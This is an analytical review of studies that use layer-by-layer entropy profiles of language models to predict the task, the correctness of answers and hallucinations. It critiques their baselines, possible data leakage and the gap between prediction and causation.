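An entropy profile can carry information about a model's output even if its rises and falls don't influence that output. Several groups have trained classifiers on profiles with known labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", and tested them on profiles they hadn't seen. The usual score is again the AUC, the percentage of pairs (one example from each class) that the classifier ranks correctly, so guessing scores 50.

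Published scores range from about 60 to almost 99. Interpreting them requires knowing what information other than the entropy profile could have predicted the label. The most obvious candidate is the text the model wrote.

### Tasks and output formats

Ali and colleagues tested whether entropy profiles depend on the task by combining children's stories from the TinyStories dataset with three kinds of instruction: continue the story, count its words, or give its main idea or subject. The instruction came before or after the story, and some prompts had the story's words shuffled. With 800 prompts per task, a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicted the task from the profile scored between 94.8 (Llama 3.2 3B) and 98.4 (Gemma 2 9B) across six models. It distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs about as well.

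The profiles came from the tokens that the models generated, which differ greatly between tasks. A model counting words writes something like "There are 112 words", while one continuing a story writes narrative prose. Digits, names and line breaks are not equally predictable, so entropy at the output will differ between such texts. It will probably differ at earlier layers too, since some kinds of token become the top prediction much earlier than others. The classifier may recognise the task only because the profile reflects the kind of text being written, in which case a program that counted digits and line breaks might do about as well.

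Shuffling the story's words doesn't address this, because the answer to a counting question is still a number. Ali and colleagues also used two wordings of each instruction, but they describe training and testing on a mixture of both. Training on one wording and testing on the other would be harder. The classifier might even fail on the third task, where "What is the main idea of the story?" and "Who is the subject of the story?" call for quite different answers.

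In the main experiment, the models always chose the most probable token. Ali and colleagues also ran Gemma 2 2B with random sampling and trained classifiers on selected layers.

| Layers in the profile | AUC |
|---|---|
| First only | 68.3 |
| Middle only | 78.8 |
| Last only | 76.8 |
| First, middle and last | 86.1 |
| All | 90.5 |

The classifier scored 13.7 points higher with the full profile than with the last layer alone, so the earlier layers' entropies contain information that the output's entropy does not. That information could still be about the text, since different kinds of token can produce different entropies at every layer.

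The same model scored 97.7 without random sampling, about 7 points higher. A model that always picks the top token tends to start its replies to a given instruction with the same few words, so many test profiles have a near-duplicate in the training set. Sampling removes some of these duplicates, but it also adds noise that would lower the score even if there were no duplicates.

The format test may have a similar problem. Ali and colleagues cut each generated text into eight windows and computed a profile for each window. If they treated the windows as separate examples, parts of the same poem could have ended up in both the training and test sets. They don't say whether they prevented this.

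A better control would have the model read the same passage after each of the three instructions and compute profiles for the same tokens each time. Any remaining difference would have to come from the instruction. Since a passage that suits one instruction will be surprising after another, the test would need passages suited to each. The same control matters for classifiers that use layer-by-layer entropy to flag harmful prompts, because a refusal is worded very differently from an ordinary answer.

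### Correct and incorrect answers

Profiles were less useful for telling whether an answer was right. Ali and colleagues had one Llama and one Gemma model answer MMLU questions with three styles of prompt, and the classifier scored between 67.2 and 73.6. Their only baseline guessed at random in proportion to the number of right and wrong answers. A more demanding baseline would use only the probability the model gave to its chosen letter.

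Some of this score could come from the classifier recognising a question's subject, because models do much better on some MMLU subjects than on others. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from two subjects, and a model gets 80% right in one and 30% in the other. A classifier that identified the subject perfectly and used no other information would have an AUC of 75. Measuring the AUC within each subject would remove this effect.

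Liu and colleagues studied the same problem with stronger baselines. Six instruction-tuned models answered MMLU questions and 6,557 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and GPT-4o judged the trivia answers. Random forests using logit-lens features scored 74.7 to 84.7 on TriviaQA and 71.1 to 93.9 on MMLU. Asking a model to rate its confidence in the answer it had just given was less reliable, scoring 51.2 to 78.3 on TriviaQA and 50.1 to 62.9 on MMLU.

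Entropy was only one of the features, however. The others were the rank of the token the model chose, its surprisal at each layer, and whether it was among the most probable tokens at that layer. Unlike entropy, these all depend on which token the model chose, so the scores can't be attributed to entropy profiles alone.

In the TriviaQA forests, entropy and surprisal at the final layer were the most important features, but forests that used every layer except the last did better than forests that used only the last. These results are compatible because the layers just below the output probably carry much of the same information, and the larger set has many times more features. A more useful comparison would measure how much the score rises when the earlier layers are added to the last one.

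Liu and colleagues also trained random forests on the raw hidden state (the residual-stream vector) at the first token of the answer, using the best layer for each model. The lens features had a higher AUC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but higher accuracy in only six. Entropy is a function of the hidden state, so by the data processing inequality it can't hold more information about correctness than the state does. The lens features had the advantage of covering all layers and more token positions. Random forests are also poorly suited to hidden states, because they split on one coordinate at a time and the relevant information may be spread over thousands. A linear classifier trained on the states from all layers would be a fairer comparison.

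Another of their measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions decoded from the residual stream before and after each feed-forward block. It scored 71.5 to 76.8 on TriviaQA but only 53.7 to 55.5 on MMLU. A layer-by-layer signal that works for open-ended answers may therefore be almost useless when the answer is a single letter.

### Entropy from three places in each layer

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or that conflict with the source text. At every layer, they decode the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream, and keep only the entropy of each resulting distribution. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so each answer becomes a list of 96 numbers. The readout includes the final normalisation, which removes the effect of vector length that complicates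 Tan and colleagues' measurements of single blocks. Yang and colleagues note that the distributions decoded from a single block aren't themselves next-token predictions.

They tested Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B on four question-answering datasets. Each dataset had 10,000 examples, half of them hallucinated. A small neural network trained on 80% of the examples and was tested on the rest. Its AUC ranged from 81.0 (Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA) to 94.3 (Gemma 2 9B on HotpotQA). ICR Probe, an earlier detector based on how each layer updates the residual stream, scored 12.1 points lower on average. The new detector scored highest in every case but one, where a classifier trained directly on hidden states scored 83.0 to its 81.0.

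The three kinds of entropy contain partly different information. A linear classifier scored 81.4 on average with the residual stream's entropy alone and 87.8 with all three. Giving it three copies of the residual stream's entropy instead of one barely changed the score, so the gain didn't come from having more inputs.

The absolute scores are less certain. The neural network with all three entropies averages 90.9 in the main results but 86.9 in a control experiment, where it does slightly worse than the linear classifier. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Adding the two blocks' entropies to those of the residual stream raised the average by 4 to 6 points in every version, so this improvement looks more reliable.

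They also compared entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each layer's distribution and the final one, which Chen and colleagues use to decide when a token has settled. In results that appear to be for Llama 3 8B, the three entropies predicted hallucination better than the divergence did on all four datasets, and adding the divergence to them barely changed the average. Even the residual entropy alone did better than the divergence on three of the four. Divergence is still the better guide to whether a layer's tokens match the output.

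### How much the earlier layers add

Yang and colleagues also report the best single layer for each model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, this was the last layer, where the residual entropy is the entropy of the model's output. It scored 83.4 by itself. Adding the entropies of the other 31 layers raised the score by 0.5 points, to 83.9, with a linear classifier and by 2 points, to 85.4, with the neural network.

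Yang and colleagues' main results would suggest a much larger contribution. They include a baseline, length-normalised entropy, which also measures uncertainty at the output but scored only 59.3 on the same model and dataset. The two measures of output entropy differ by 24 points, presumably because they use different tokens or combine them differently. The paper doesn't specify which token positions Yang and colleagues used for their own entropies. A fair baseline would take the last layer's entropy at the same positions.

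On HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the best single layer was often early. For Gemma 2 9B, it was the second layer on HaluEval, with a score of 69.9, and the third on SQuAD 2.0, with 74.9. At such early layers, the logit lens may mostly reflect the token the model has just read. A difference already visible there may come from how the answers are worded, for example if hallucinated answers end with a full stop more often than correct ones. A classifier trained on the text of the answers would show how much of the score wording explains.

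### Who wrote the scored answers?

A hallucination detector is meant to catch a model's own errors. Yang and colleagues describe their method as tracking certainty during generation, but the model processes a complete answer in a single pass. The single pass alone doesn't show who wrote the answer, because a researcher can have a model generate an answer and then feed it back to the same model.

For HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the answers were almost certainly supplied rather than generated by the model, because Yang and colleagues use the labels that come with these datasets, and labels written in advance can't show whether a newly generated answer is right. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, they mention only a fixed preprocessing procedure. They explain their method in terms of wrong tokens that the context forces on the model, which suggests that these answers were supplied too, but they don't make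 this clear.

What the classifier detects depends on whether the dataset supplies the wrong answer or the model generates it. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the dataset supplies "Sydney". A model that would have answered "Canberra" may become uncertain when it processes "Sydney", and the classifier could detect the conflict between the text and what the model has learned. A model that generates "Sydney" itself may show no such conflict. A classifier could therefore score very well on wrong answers supplied by the dataset and still miss those the model generates.

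Liu and colleagues used answers that the models had generated, and their classifier scores on TriviaQA were lower than Yang and colleagues' for two of the three models that both papers tested. The scores were 74.7 in Liu and colleagues' experiment and 91.1 in Yang and colleagues' for Gemma 2 9B, and 79.0 and 88.6 for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2.5-7B they were about the same (82.6 and 81.0). The studies also differ in their features, classifiers and amounts of data, so the gaps can't be attributed to the origin of the answers alone.

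The detector transferred well between datasets. When Yang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it averaged 84.8, compared with 90.7 when they used the same dataset for both. ICR Probe averaged 73.8 in the same transfer test. A single classifier trained on all four datasets scored only about 1.4 points lower than separate classifiers for each dataset.

These tests make it unlikely that the classifier depends on a peculiarity of one dataset, but it could still depend on one that several datasets share, such as wrong answers being longer than right ones. Training on supplied answers and testing on answers the model wrote would show whether the classifier works on the errors it is meant to catch.

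### Collapse depth and mathematical reasoning

Meng and colleagues reduce the profile to one number per answer, called collapse depth. For each token, they find the first of seven measured layers to meet their 0.25-nat threshold and divide that layer's number by the model's total number of layers. For example, a token that first meets the threshold at layer 16 of 28 has a value of 0.57. They then average these values over all tokens in the answer.

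Meng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. The share of correct solutions rose steadily from 17% among those with the lowest collapse depths to 41% among those with the highest. On a harder set of problems, accuracy in the highest group was about 2.6 times that in the lowest. Yet the AUC was only about 60, which they call near chance. Comparing the extremes leaves out the many solutions in between, and most solutions were wrong even in the highest group.

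Problem difficulty may account for part of this weak relationship. Meng and colleagues also report a pairwise ranking accuracy barely above one-half. The AUC already compares every correct solution with every incorrect one, so the pairwise accuracy probably covers only pairs of solutions to the same problem. If so, some of the AUC comes from later collapse on easier problems, which doesn't help in choosing between two solutions to one problem.

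Repetition is another possible explanation. A model stuck in a loop can copy its earlier text, so the entropy of those tokens may fall at an early layer, and its solution will usually be wrong. Comparing solutions of similar length, after removing repetitive ones, would test this.

Even a weak signal can be useful when a method applies it many times. Meng and colleagues built a sampling method that favours solutions in proportion to

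p(x)^4 × exp(5 × D(x)),

where p(x) is the model's probability for the whole solution x and D(x) is its collapse depth. The method repeatedly rewrites part of a solution and uses this formula to decide whether to keep the change. Including the depth term improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gain of about 4 points. This is decent evidence that collapse depth contains something that the solution's probability doesn't, although they report no variation between repeated runs.

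They also conclude that collapse depth is more informative than final-layer entropy, but their results support this conclusion less well. The table shows the accuracy of different rules for picking one of 16 solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Rule for picking a solution | MATH500 | DeepMind500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 68.4% | 46.5% | 34.3% |
| Final-layer entropy | 68.7% | 47.9% | 36.9% |
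| Collapse depth | 63.2% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Probability and collapse depth | 71.6% | 54.8% | 36.2% |

Final-layer entropy alone did better than collapse depth on all three benchmarks. Meng and colleagues base their conclusion on a comparison with the full sampling method, which also uses the solution's probability and searches for solutions differently. These results don't show how well probability combined with final-layer entropy would do.

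Entropy that stays high until late layers is associated with correct mathematical solutions here, whereas Yang and colleagues report that hallucinated answers tend to keep higher entropy across layers. Both findings could be right, because long mathematical solutions are very different from short factual answers. But a classifier trained on one could easily fail on the other, and high entropy in the middle layers can't have a fixed meaning such as "careful" or "confused".

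### Baselines

Four baselines would make these studies much easier to interpret.

| Baseline | What a score close to the profile's would suggest | Where the main experiments include it |
|---|---|---|
| Final-layer entropy | Earlier layers add little | Ali and colleagues for one task experiment; Liu and colleagues, combined with other features; Meng and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, averaged differently |
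| Text of the output | The profile mainly reflects what was written | None |
| Length of the output | Length gives the label away | None |
| Full hidden states | Little is lost by reducing each state to its entropy | Liu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues |

Studies should also combine the simple baselines in one classifier. If a classifier using final-layer entropy, text and length scores 88, and adding the entropy profile raises the score to 89, the profile contributes little, even if a classifier using only the profile scores 87. A rise from 75 to 89 would show that the profile contains a good deal of information that the baselines lack.

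### Why prediction isn't causation

Even if high entropy at layer 12 predicts wrong answers after all these controls, that wouldn't show that the entropy contributes to the errors. Later layers take the residual-stream vector itself as input, and the readout's entropy is only one summary of that vector.

The vector might have high entropy because the question contains a rare name, and the model might answer incorrectly because it rarely encountered the relevant fact in training. Entropy and errors would then be correlated, but lowering the entropy wouldn't supply the missing fact. An accurate classifier also doesn't show which components produced the difference in entropy.

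A detector that reliably flags wrong answers is useful regardless of why it works, as long as conditions stay the same. But if it relies on wrong answers being longer, it may stop working when someone tells the model to be brief.

The sampling method of Meng and colleagues improves accuracy but does not show whether entropy affects it, because the method changes which solution is returned, not what the model's layers compute. Skipping layers with large entropy changes does alter the computation, but it removes everything those layers do. A more specific experiment would take questions the model gets wrong, alter the vector at layer 12 so that the entropy of its next-token prediction matches the level typical of correct answers, and then run the remaining layers. Many different alterations produce the same entropy, so the experiment would need to test several. If only some of them improved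 accuracy, the cause would be something else about those alterations, and entropy would be at most an indicator of it.
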